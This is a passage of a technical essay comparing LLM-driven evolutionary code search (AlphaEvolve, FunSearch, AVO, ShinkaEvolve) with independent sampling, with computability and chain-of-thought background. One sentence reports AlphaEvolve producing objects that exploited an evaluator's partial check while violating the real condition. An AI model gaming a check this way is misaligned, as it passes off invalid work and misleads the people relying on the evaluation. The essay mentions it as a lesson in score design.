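For the edit step to preserve the current distribution exactly, the system would have to use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard correction for edits that are more likely in one direction than in the other. It accepts an edit from x to x′ with probability

min{1, e^(β(R(x′) − R(x))) · [p₀(x′)/p₀(x)] · [Q(x | x′)/Q(x′ | x)]},

where β has its current value and Q(x′ | x) is the probability that the model turns x into x′. The formula needs four probabilities from the model: the priors of both programs and the chances of the edit and of its exact reversal. Commercial APIs return text and do not expose these numbers. SMCEvolve therefore sets the product of the two bracketed ratios to 1 and decides by reward alone.

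In a small example, two programs, A and B, have the same prior and reward, so the target gives them equal probability. The model turns A into B with probability 0.2 and B into A with probability 0.02. The exact rule accepts one in ten of the moves from A to B, which makes accepted moves equally likely in both directions. The reward-only rule accepts all of them, so in the long run the search is at B 91% of the time.

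Jiang and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that models tend to make local edits, for which both ratios should be close to 1 or partly cancel. That is plausible when an edit changes a parameter, but much less so for two of the system's four editing prompts, which ask the model to rewrite the program from scratch. They also cite the high acceptance rates in their runs. But the system calculates acceptance from rewards alone, so a high rate can't show that the missing ratios are near 1.

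The search may still work well under the reward-only rule. If the model's edits drift towards better designs, as from A to B, the exact rule would hold back a useful tendency. But the reward-only rule loses the link to the prior, because it tilts whatever distribution the model's edits would produce on their own, and that distribution may be far from the prior. It also removes the zero-prior barrier. The exact rule would reject any program with p₀ = 0, but the reward-only rule doesn't use p₀, so a program that truncated sampling excludes as a direct answer can survive if some edit produces it.

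Jiang and colleagues list further approximations, including the changing mix of prompts and the exchange of programs between the two populations. They describe AlphaEvolve as the special case of their framework with one edit per parent and no rejections. Their guarantee does not cover AlphaEvolve, because without the acceptance step the edits need not preserve the current distribution.

### What no revision of code can change

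Computability theory sets a hard limit on code revision, though a remote one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers decision tasks, which require answering a yes-or-no question about every natural number, such as whether it is prime. A resource A is anything a procedure can consult for answers, such as a database. The class C(A) contains every decision task that can be solved by some procedure that has access to A and always halts, given unlimited time and memory.

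Suppose a process revises its solver, its evaluator and even the code that makes the revisions. Lu proves that if an ordinary program with access to A could carry out every step, and the process always halts with the right answer, then the task was already in C(A). This is because one fixed program can simulate the entire process by treating the changing code as data. Such a process therefore cannot solve the halting problem relative to A, which is the problem of deciding which programs with access to A eventually stop.

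With deterministic decoding and a cap on the steps per call, a frozen model is a computable function, so calling it adds nothing to C(A). The evaluator and the environment, which Lu counts as resources, can add something, so freezing the weights is not enough to fix the limit. If the evaluator is ordinary software running on fixed data, the class stays the same. If it reports laboratory measurements or human judgements, those answers form a further resource E, and the limit becomes whatever is computable from A and E together, which may or may not be a larger class.

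Lu also gives a simpler reason why outside answers matter. If a process cannot distinguish two situations that require different answers, no rule it follows can be right in both, however long it computes. Lu's example is a person who privately picks 0 or 1 and wants the process to output that number. In a milder case from program search, a model may be unable to tell from the code which of two routines runs faster on a particular chip, but the evaluator can time them.

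The theorem cannot distinguish a thousand edits from one generation, because with a software evaluator both stay inside the same class. It is even less relevant to a search for a single construction. For example, a packing of 26 circles is a finite list of numbers that a trivial program can print. Lu notes more generally that a solver can include any fixed finite artefact in its code without leaving C(A).

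The limit also doesn't imply that improvement must be small. Lu writes that staying within one class "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps extending a table of precomputed answers. The number of inputs it can answer quickly grows without bound, but it never leaves the class it started in. Conversely, a search can be computable but infeasible, such as trying all of the roughly 10^198 possible programs of 100 characters.

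### What a fixed network gains from written steps

Lu's definition leaves out time and memory, which longer outputs and repeated calls provide. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential operations when it answers immediately. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that without intermediate steps, the network's depth bounds the length of a serial computation, and that writing T steps raises the bound to T.

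*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which additional problems a transformer can solve on an input of n tokens when it generates intermediate tokens before answering.

| Steps written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
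| About n | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the input once. Tracking five objects through a long series of swaps is one such task, and most theorists believe it lies outside TC⁰. A person can do it easily by noting the new order after each swap, and a transformer with n written steps can do the same.

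The construction behind the table simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move for one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer's attention mechanism retrieves the most recent token that wrote there. A transformer can therefore simulate t steps of the machine with t written steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer with t written steps in roughly t² + n² steps, which bounds the extra power. The construction needs some idealisations, including numerical precision that grows with the length of the text and a slightly altered form of normalisation between layers.

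*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can always solve more problems if given enough additional steps. For any ε above zero and any reasonable number of steps r that is at least the input length n, transformers with r^(1+ε) steps can solve some problems that no transformer with on the order of r steps can. For r = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this compares 10,000 steps with about 25,000, although the theorem holds only as inputs grow without limit. The proof is by contradiction and doesn't identify a practical task that needs the extra steps.

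A search of 1,000 edits at 6,000 tokens each generates six million tokens, but these theorems don't apply to it directly because they assume that each step has access to all the earlier ones. The model starts each edit with only the prompt, so anything it worked out in previous generations is lost unless it was saved in a program, a score or a note.

### What a fixed network gains from outside storage

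External memory removes a different limit. A model with a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so with deterministic decoding it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, shows that external memory is enough to remove this limit for Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights.

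The memory is a dictionary that maps names to values. One entry holds the next prompt. Software fetches that prompt, adds the symbol from the current tape position and sends the text to the model. The model's reply assigns a new symbol to that position, moves one place left or right and specifies the next prompt. Simple pattern matching extracts and stores these assignments, and the cycle repeats until the next instruction is "halt". The prompts encode a known 15-state, two-symbol universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. To verify the simulation, Schuurmans only had to check that the model replies correctly to a small, finite set of prompts.

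How much of the computation the model itself performs is debatable. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the pattern matching does part of the computation, and gives a construction without it. In that construction, the model simulates the same machine by generating text indefinitely, following 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. As Lu points out, this still requires unlimited storage for the growing text and no cap on running time. A short sliding window that discards earlier text would not be enough.

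An archive of programs is also external storage, so a code-editing search can use more information than fits in one prompt. But in Schuurmans's system, a person wrote the instructions that made the memory useful, and the model only had to evaluate simple if-then statements correctly. An automated search has to discover useful steps on its own.

### What is computable and what a model finds

The theorems on written intermediate steps guarantee that, for each problem in a class, some transformer solves it. The transformer's weights are set by hand in the proofs and may differ from problem to problem, but a frozen model has only one set. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper limits also apply to trained models, but that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

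Another reason not to rely too heavily on these results for code is that the program a model writes runs on an ordinary computer, with loops and as much memory as the machine has. A single generation of 20 lines can start an optimiser that performs billions of operations, so the network's limits on serial computation restrict how much work goes into choosing the program, not what the program can compute. A sequence of edits adds to that work and brings in the results of running the earlier programs. Whether this leads to a better program depends on how often the model proposes a useful edit to the code in its prompt, and none of the theorems gives that rate.

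## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: discoveries made by repeated editing

Only experiments can show how often a frozen model proposes a useful edit. The best-known such experiments come from Google DeepMind, which presented FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

### FunSearch

FunSearch pairs a pretrained language model with an evaluator in an evolutionary search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) reports that it beat the best known results on important open problems. One of these problems is finding large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around from one edge to the opposite one. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. With eight coordinates there are 6,561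 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

The model wrote a short Python function to rank points, rather than listing the 512 points directly. A fixed program written by the researchers then went through the points in that order, adding each one if the set stayed valid. The model's weights stayed fixed, although later variants of FunSearch fine-tune the model during the search.

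FunSearch used small models trained only on code, and larger ones didn't improve its results. It made up for the models' size by generating many programs. For one instance of a related problem, it generated two million, at a cloud cost of $800 to $1,400 according to Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*. That is less than a tenth of a cent per program. To keep the search from settling on one idea, FunSearch divided its archive into separate populations, or islands. It periodically emptied the worst islands and refilled them with programs from the others.

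### How AlphaEvolve builds and tests a program

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch needed, and can edit a whole file instead of one function. The user supplies an evaluator and a complete initial program, and marks the parts that the system may change. Novikov and colleagues note that these parts can be trivial at first, such as one-line functions that return a constant.

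The cycle is the same as in the circle-packing example, except that each prompt includes, besides the parent, several other earlier programs with their scores and any background the user provides, such as equations or a relevant article. If the code is short, the model can write a complete new version instead of edits.

AlphaEvolve uses two frozen models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast enough to generate many proposals, while the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally provides better ones. AlphaEvolve can also use a model to write new prompt instructions and evolve them in a separate database, so the prompts can improve during a run while the weights stay fixed.

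AlphaEvolve tests each new program in a cascade, starting with small, easy tests and running harder ones only if the program does well. When a full evaluation takes hours, this saves most of the computing time that bad programs would use. Its archive uses islands, as FunSearch's did, along with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type even if other types score higher.

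The user also decides whether the evolving program should construct a mathematical object directly or search for one. For many of the mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved search programs. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best object that earlier programs had found. Several programs in a row often contributed to the final record, with early ones making large gains and later ones fine-tuning. This complicates any comparison with a single generation, because even if the model could easily write the last program in one go, running that program from scratch might not reproduce the record without the objects that earlier programs found.

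### Forty-eight multiplications

The AlphaEvolve result that drew the most attention is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4×4 case. The saving matters mainly for large matrices, which can be split repeatedly into smaller blocks, with the method applied at each level. The work for n×n matrices then grows as about n^2.793 instead of n^2.807.

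Finding such a method means writing a certain 16×16×16 table of numbers as a sum of 48 terms, each the product of three lists of 16 complex numbers. The 2,304 numbers in these lists must reproduce all 4,096 entries of the table exactly.

These numbers came from a numerical optimiser that AlphaEvolve edited, not directly from the model. The initial program was a standard optimiser with random starting values, a measure of error and the widely used Adam method for reducing that error. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts on a set of matrix sizes, and recorded the smallest number of terms and the fraction of starts that achieved it. Because the fraction counted towards the score, an edit that made the optimiser succeed more often scored higher even if it set no record. To exclude rounding errors, the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer before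 checking the result.

Novikov and colleagues print the difference between the initial program and an evolved one, which took 15 edits. The evolved program is 150 lines longer, and its tunable settings rise from two to 13. The additions include:

- smaller starting values and a weight-decay term in the optimiser;
- random noise on the numbers and on their updates;
- a soft limit on large values that tightens and loosens in cycles;
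- a penalty that pulls the numbers towards integers and half-integers, and grows stronger over the run.

The AlphaEvolve paper presents the program as a general example of edits for faster matrix multiplication and doesn't state that it is the one that found the 48-multiplication method. The paper also shows only the program's first and last versions. Without the 15 separate steps and their scores, readers can't tell which edits raised the score, which depended on others, or whether three or four would have been enough.

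At a dozen tokens per line, the additions come to about 1,800 tokens, so the final program would easily fit into one generation. Most of the techniques are also familiar in numerical optimisation, and the integer penalty wasn't entirely the model's idea, since the prompt had asked for solutions close to whole numbers. But the model seems unlikely to produce all of these techniques together, with workable settings, in a single generation. This case resembles the six-change program, but nobody has measured the probabilities.

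Mathematicians have since improved the method without reducing its 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) uses a change of coordinates that preserves this count to obtain a version with only rational coefficients. It works in any number system where 2 has an inverse. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more accurate version.

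Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years, but a footnote by Dumas and colleagues mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result, which makes the claim to be first less certain. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known multiplication count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes, but only matched it for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

### The same initial program every time

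A record alone can't show that editing earlier programs was necessary, so Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, which are runs with one part of the system removed. In the most relevant one, "no evolution", the model receives the same initial program every time, so no proposal builds on an earlier one.

The two tasks were finding methods for matrix multiplication and working on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the largest known number from 592 to 593.

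| Run | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always received the initial program | Both |
| No context in the prompt | The prompt left out explicit background on the problem | Both |
| No meta prompt evolution | The system did not evolve its prompt instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| No full-file evolution | Only the error measure could change | Matrix multiplication |
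| Small base LLM only | One small model replaced the mixture | Matrix multiplication |

Novikov and colleagues plot the score of each version against the fraction of the compute budget used, averaged over all targets and three runs with different random seeds. They conclude that every component contributes a significant improvement. But they give no figures for the gaps between versions, and the scores are averaged across targets, so we can't tell how many multiplications or spheres evolution accounts for.

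The "no evolution" run is a good control in one respect, because it keeps the models, the evaluator and the initial program the same. Its lower score is direct evidence that, on these two tasks, editing earlier programs works better than making many separate edits to the first one. The other ablations suggest that the proposals were good enough for this to work because background information and a stronger model both raise the chance of a useful edit, and access to the whole file allows changes in several components.

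The control is weaker as a test against independent sampling in general. Both matrix multiplication runs began with a simple optimiser, and a model that has to edit weak code may do worse than one that writes a new program from the task description. The researchers also found that adding their own ideas to the initial program improved the results for some matrix sizes, so a better initial program might have narrowed the gap. In the kissing number task, it is also unclear whether the control could start from the best arrangement of spheres found so far. If it couldn't, part of the gap comes from saving arrangements rather than code.

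The compute budget is another problem, because Novikov and colleagues don't specify whether it counts tokens, proposals or total computing time. The sixfold difference in tokens that Oved and colleagues measured should be smaller here, since the control also has a program in its prompt. For matrix multiplication, the difference may hardly matter, because running an optimiser from many random starts probably takes more compute than generating the code. Gideoni and colleagues later ran a budget-matched test on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

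Google DeepMind has not published AlphaEvolve's code, so outside researchers can't settle these questions by rerunning the ablation, but they can build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. This makes AlphaEvolve's results more credible, but it doesn't show how the "no evolution" run would have done with a different budget or initial program.

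The results that Google put to use also lack a control. One is a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. The rule is a formula with four terms, which a model could easily write in one generation, but without a set of independent samples we can't tell how likely it was to do so. Another result made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This may help Google train later models, but it didn't change the models used in the search.

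Editing did much worse against a similar control in Smith's experiments. The task was to write a program that finds short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. An agent repeatedly stated a hypothesis, predicted a score, changed the code, ran it and compared the result with the prediction. Seven of ten versions of this loop failed to beat repeated one-shot draws from the same model and prompt. The full version scored below the one-shot draws and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

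Smith concludes that such agents only sample, select and remix what training has put into the weights. But the best version in the experiment was also a loop, and its prompt contained only the problem, the interface and the last attempt. The experiment may therefore be stronger evidence against elaborate instructions than against editing.

### Sixty-seven problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives the broadest picture of where AlphaEvolve works. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried it on 67 problems and reported the failures as well. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems and matched it on 36, which leaves eight where it fell short.

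Many of AlphaEvolve's records are only slight improvements. The white paper by Novikov and colleagues lists an improvement from 2.6340 to 2.6358 for packing circles to maximize the sum of their radii, and one from 0.380926 to 0.380924 for Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could perhaps have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often without being experts in the field.

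The four mathematicians found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems that could be solved by combining standard ideas, but where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This pattern follows from the arithmetic of small edits, since selection can collect standard ideas one at a time but can't break a single deep insight into smaller steps.

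The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve with between two and 20 parallel threads on a problem about autocorrelations (how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself). With more threads, it beat the previous record sooner but needed more model calls in total. If the calls were independent draws, the total needed would be roughly the same regardless of how many ran at once. The extra calls suggest that proposals are more useful when they can build on the results of earlier ones, although the researchers describe the data as noisy.

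On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. This made it far cheaper overall, and beating the record cost only a few dollars. But on a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

The search for small Nikodym sets was also the clearest case of AlphaEvolve needing a hint. In a finite plane of q² points, a Nikodym set is a collection of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The aim is to find the smallest such set. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to leave about q^(3/2) points out of the set. AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 101² = 10,201, that is roughly 94,000 points instead of about a million,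 ignoring constant factors.

The researchers then ran the experiment again and told AlphaEvolve that the smaller size was possible, without explaining how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known result. So the model could produce these programs, but the first search didn't find them. Adding that fact to the prompt made more difference than all the edits of the first run. The hint came from people who already knew the answer, so it wouldn't be available for an open problem.

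AlphaEvolve always did much better with a specialist in the problem than with a non-specialist, and insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. In one experiment, the researchers gave it hints from a paper with a complicated construction. After a few hundred iterations, it reproduced the construction and slightly improved it.

People also choose the score, which can determine whether small edits lead to progress. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on distances made the search faster and more successful than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs, which doesn't change when two cylinders merely move closer together. Some scores had loopholes. When the evaluator checked only certain points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, AlphaEvolve sometimes found objects that passed the check but violated the condition elsewhere.

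The four mathematicians spent at most a few hours on average preparing a problem, but the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In such cases, people revise the problem between runs while the model revises programs within each run, so crediting the whole result to the model's edits would overstate what those edits achieved.

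People can also find things in a program that they did not ask for. In October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations (orderings of a set of items) that score highly on a measure of complexity. Quanta Magazine reports that it wrote about 50 lines of Python overnight. One of the mathematicians noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two. Studying that case, they found that the permutations between such a pair form a high-dimensional cube, which nobody had noticed before. The evaluator had not scored programs for finding cubes, so this part of the discovery came from reading the code.

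### AVO: a whole agent run for each edit

In AlphaEvolve, the model makes its edit without being able to run the code first. NVIDIA's Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) remove this restriction. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, describe earlier systems by the formula

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)),

where P is the archive, fixed software samples the parents and the model generates one child. AVO replaces both steps with Agent(P, K, f), a coding agent that has access to all earlier versions, a library of documents K and the evaluator f. The agent decides what to read, changes the code, compiles and tests it, and repairs errors. It commits a new version only if that version passes the correctness tests and scores at least as well as the best earlier one.

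The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, with its conversation history as its memory. Its main task was to speed up the attention kernel, the graphics-chip program that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another. Over seven days, the agent tried more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions. The resulting kernel was 0.4 to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source kernel, on the variant in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. On the unrestricted variant, it was 1.8 to 2.4% faster than cuDNN for longer inputs and not measurably faster for shorter ones. These are small margins over code that experts had tuned for months, and the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code.

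One pair of edits shows how the value of a change can depend on an earlier one. Groups of threads on the chip have different jobs and share a fixed number of registers, its fastest storage. Version 30 let the group that corrects intermediate results start on one half of the work while the chip was still computing the other. Any delay in that group now held up the whole kernel. Measurements then showed that the group was short of registers, so version 33 raised its allotment from 80 to 88, taking most of the extra registers from a group that had some to spare. This made the unrestricted variant 2.1% faster. The same change would probably have achieved less before version 30. A model making both edits in a single generation without tools would have had to predict the new bottleneck instead of measuring it.

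Chen, Ye and colleagues also compared AVO with three earlier evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, on three other attention tasks. With about 11 hours per task, AVO beat the strongest earlier system by 22 to 39%. The researchers attribute the gain to the agent, but they matched the systems on elapsed time, not tokens, and don't state whether the other systems used the same model.

Even an agent that tests its own code can get stuck. AVO has a supervision mechanism that detects a lack of progress, reviews the history and suggests new directions. Without it, the best kernel after 24 hours took 34.6 microseconds on one task instead of 18.4. Removing the document library had much less effect on this task, giving a time of 18.8 microseconds. When progress stalled, the agent often switched between fast versions that gave wrong answers and correct versions that were slower, which is the pattern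 a fitness valley would produce.

A further experiment compared eight separate runs, each a 32-hour chain of edits, with eight runs that exchanged programs every four hours, using the same total computing time for each group. The best program from the sharing runs was 4.0 to 12.6% faster than the best from the separate runs, depending on the task. The researchers call the result preliminary, but it supports building on earlier programs over keeping the best of several independent attempts. Because the separate runs also built on earlier programs, the experiment measures the benefit of sharing between chains. AVO has no counterpart to AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" run, in which the agent would start from the initial program each time.

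## Nine mathematical bounds: sequential search against independent sampling at equal cost

The AlphaEvolve paper compared the full system with a "no evolution" run that repeatedly edited one initial program, but the budget is unclear. Gideoni and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They spent the same amount of money on each method and, for independent sampling, gave the model only the task. In each problem, a program constructs an object, such as a packing, a set of integers or a function, that proves a bound on an unknown quantity, and a better object gives a tighter bound.

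### Three ways to spend $20

The budget was $20 in model fees per problem. Independent sampling spent it on separate programs written from the task description.

Sequential conditioned sampling begins with 20 programs written the same way. It then picks three at random from those that ran without an error, adds them and their bounds to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten such rounds it starts again from nothing, six times in all. The model can see which of the three did best, but the selection doesn't favour better programs.

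ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is a full evolutionary system. It divides its archive into islands, selects high-scoring parents more often, shows the model several earlier programs, and rejects proposals that are too similar to existing ones.

| Method | Earlier programs in the prompt | Selection by score | Programs generated per problem | Problems where it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
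| Independent sampling | None | Only at the end | 2,000 | 4 of 9 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | Three, picked at random | Only at the end | 1,200 | 6 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Parent and others from the archive | At every step | Varied with price | – |

These counts come from the February 2026 version, and the October 2026 revision leaves them unchanged. Both simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro with at most 1,024 reasoning tokens per program. ShinkaEvolve had the same cap on reasoning but also used some cheaper models. It was not competitive with its default settings, so Gideoni and colleagues adjusted a few of them in its favour.

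The counts are too small to rank the three methods. If two equally good methods competed on nine problems without ties, one of them would win six or more about half the time. Ties also count in favour of the simple methods here. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so one lucky or unlucky run can decide each comparison. Its results varied between runs in circle packing, where it found its best packing in only one of three runs when the prompt contained no expert hints.

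ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing contains hints that someone probably wrote after watching the system make mistakes. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the same prompt to the simple methods, independent sampling reached 2.626 and sequential conditioned sampling reached 2.621, and both had done better without it. A different prompt, which included a function for computing the largest possible radii exactly, let independent sampling find ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. So a single generation can produce a packing program as good as those from long searches if a person supplies the right subroutine.

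### One inequality, written differently

The largest gain in the whole experiment came from changing a problem's formulation. The problem is an uncertainty inequality, a statement about how a function f relates to its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For every even function f such that neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero,

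A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C,

and the task is to find out how large C can be. Any allowed function gives an upper bound on C, so a search looks for a function that makes the product small.

The mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger had used functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π)·x,

where the H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard family. Such a function equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply A(f)². Requiring f(0) = 0 fixes one coefficient and leaves three free. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number doesn't move the points where f changes sign, so the search really has only two numbers to find. A short program can do that almost exhaustively. The mathematicians' bound was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve used the same form and got 0.3521, and so did every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

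They then allowed coefficients up to α₇, and rescaled the polynomials because the usual version causes numerical errors at high orders. Every method now reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the form with more coefficients lowered it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

But 0.3482 is not a record. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* traces the history of the bound, including AlphaEvolve's later work with Laguerre polynomials. In that work, AlphaEvolve chose the function's double roots, where the function touches zero without crossing it.

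| Form of the function | Source of the bound | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite, three free coefficients | Gonçalves and two co-authors | 0.3523 |
| Hermite, three free coefficients | AlphaEvolve and all three methods above | 0.3521 |
| Hermite, seven free coefficients | All three methods above | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre | Earlier work by mathematicians | 0.32831 |
| Laguerre, 12 double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.32159 |
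| Not yet published | Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves | 0.3102 |

Most of the progress in the table comes from people choosing a better form. With Laguerre polynomials, AlphaEvolve needed six double roots to match the mathematicians' 0.32831, and added more to get below it. The unpublished work suggests that the best function may not be smooth enough for this approach, in which case further progress would need another form.

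A search could still find a new form. In the Hermite version, the evaluator accepts only three coefficients, so no sequence of edits could have introduced a fourth. *TurboEvolve* reports scores on the uncertainty inequality under an evaluator that seems to allow a wider range of functions. The system's best score with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.3521, the same as the score with three Hermite coefficients, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.3288. Unless that evaluator has a loophole, the newer model's programs probably used a richer form that nobody had prescribed.

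Gideoni and colleagues also tested the reverse change, making the search space smaller. In circle packing, all three methods scored 2.514 when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, compared with about 2.64 normally. In Paul Erdős's overlap problem, where lower scores are better, all three reached 0.3824 when the step function could have only ten steps, compared with about 0.381 normally. They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method.

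I find their evidence for the importance of the search space convincing, but ties in a small space are weak evidence about methods.

 

If every method can find the best object that the rules allow, all of them will tie, however different they are on harder problems.

### Simple selection or no sequence at all

The claim that elaborate selection adds little on these problems is easily confused with the claim that building on earlier programs adds little. The nine-bounds experiment is often relevant to both.

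The data support the claim about selection better than the claim that sequence is useless. Sequential conditioned sampling has no islands and no preference for good parents, yet it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on most problems. But its later prompts contain earlier programs and their bounds, so it is still a sequential search, and its success can't show that sequence is useless. That claim rests on independent sampling's four out of nine. ShinkaEvolve was run once per problem, and there was at least one tie on a problem with two numbers to find.

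The October revision adds a result that favours independent sampling more strongly. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for fast approximate methods for hard optimisation tasks, each method generated 50 programs per problem. Independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste some of a small budget on partial edits, or may keep developing an early idea that turns out to be poor. Fifty programs is a short search, so this result is weak evidence about searches that run for thousands. For larger budgets, they point to later work on formal proofs, where a very simple evolutionary method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment, but that work again compares one sequential search with another.

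*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests the effect of sequential editing more directly, with simple selection and no archive. In each round, a frozen model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and one of them replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The control makes the same number of model calls but always edits the initial program, much like AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" run. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so their token counts should differ much less than those of an archive-based search and sampling from the task alone.

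With three runs per method, editing the best program clearly did best on circle packing. It produced the best single result on Erdős's overlap problem, although the control's average was high too. On a problem about sums and differences of integer sets, the methods did not differ significantly, and each reached the same top score of about 1.1095. OpenEvolve also stopped at 1.1095 when Gideoni and colleagues ran it with other models, but AlphaEvolve reached 1.158. The problem seems to have a fitness valley that neither repeated sampling nor simple hill climbing crosses.

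The best circle packing from Beck and colleagues scored 2.635983. It took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or 7,168 model calls, so its lineage is at most 14 edits long. The model, gpt-oss-20b, is small and has open weights. On this problem, a short sequence of edits helped a great deal, and an archive wasn't needed.

### What one proposal costs

The token-matched comparison by Oved and colleagues covers three search strategies. OpenEvolve uses islands and an archive, EvoX also changes its selection rule during the run, and AdaEvolve adapts its search during the run. Each strategy ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. The control drew 8,000 independent programs per task. The strategies and the control all used gpt-5-mini.

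The table shows the average price of a proposal and how far each strategy leads independent sampling when both use the same number of tokens. The Cloudcast task is to send data between cloud regions cheaply, and the PRISM task is to schedule work on language-model servers. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

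| Strategy | Tokens per proposal | Heilbronn | Circle packing | Cloudcast | Transaction scheduling | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 22,985 | 27% | 1% | −1% | 2% | under 1% |
| EvoX | 26,992 | 28% | 4% | 5% | 4% | under 1% |
| AdaEvolve | 33,907 | 23% | 4% | 5% | 2% | under 1% |

Proposals cost more as a run goes on because the programs in the prompt grow. On a single task, one strategy's proposals can cost 1.9 times as much as another's, so even two searches can't be compared fairly by number of proposals. Counting model calls hardly helps, because later calls are also longer.

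Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage over independent sampling largely vanishes when both use the same number of tokens, but their figures suggest a more qualified reading. Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens gave independent sampling about six times as many attempts, yet lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. The lead was already small on most tasks before the switch.

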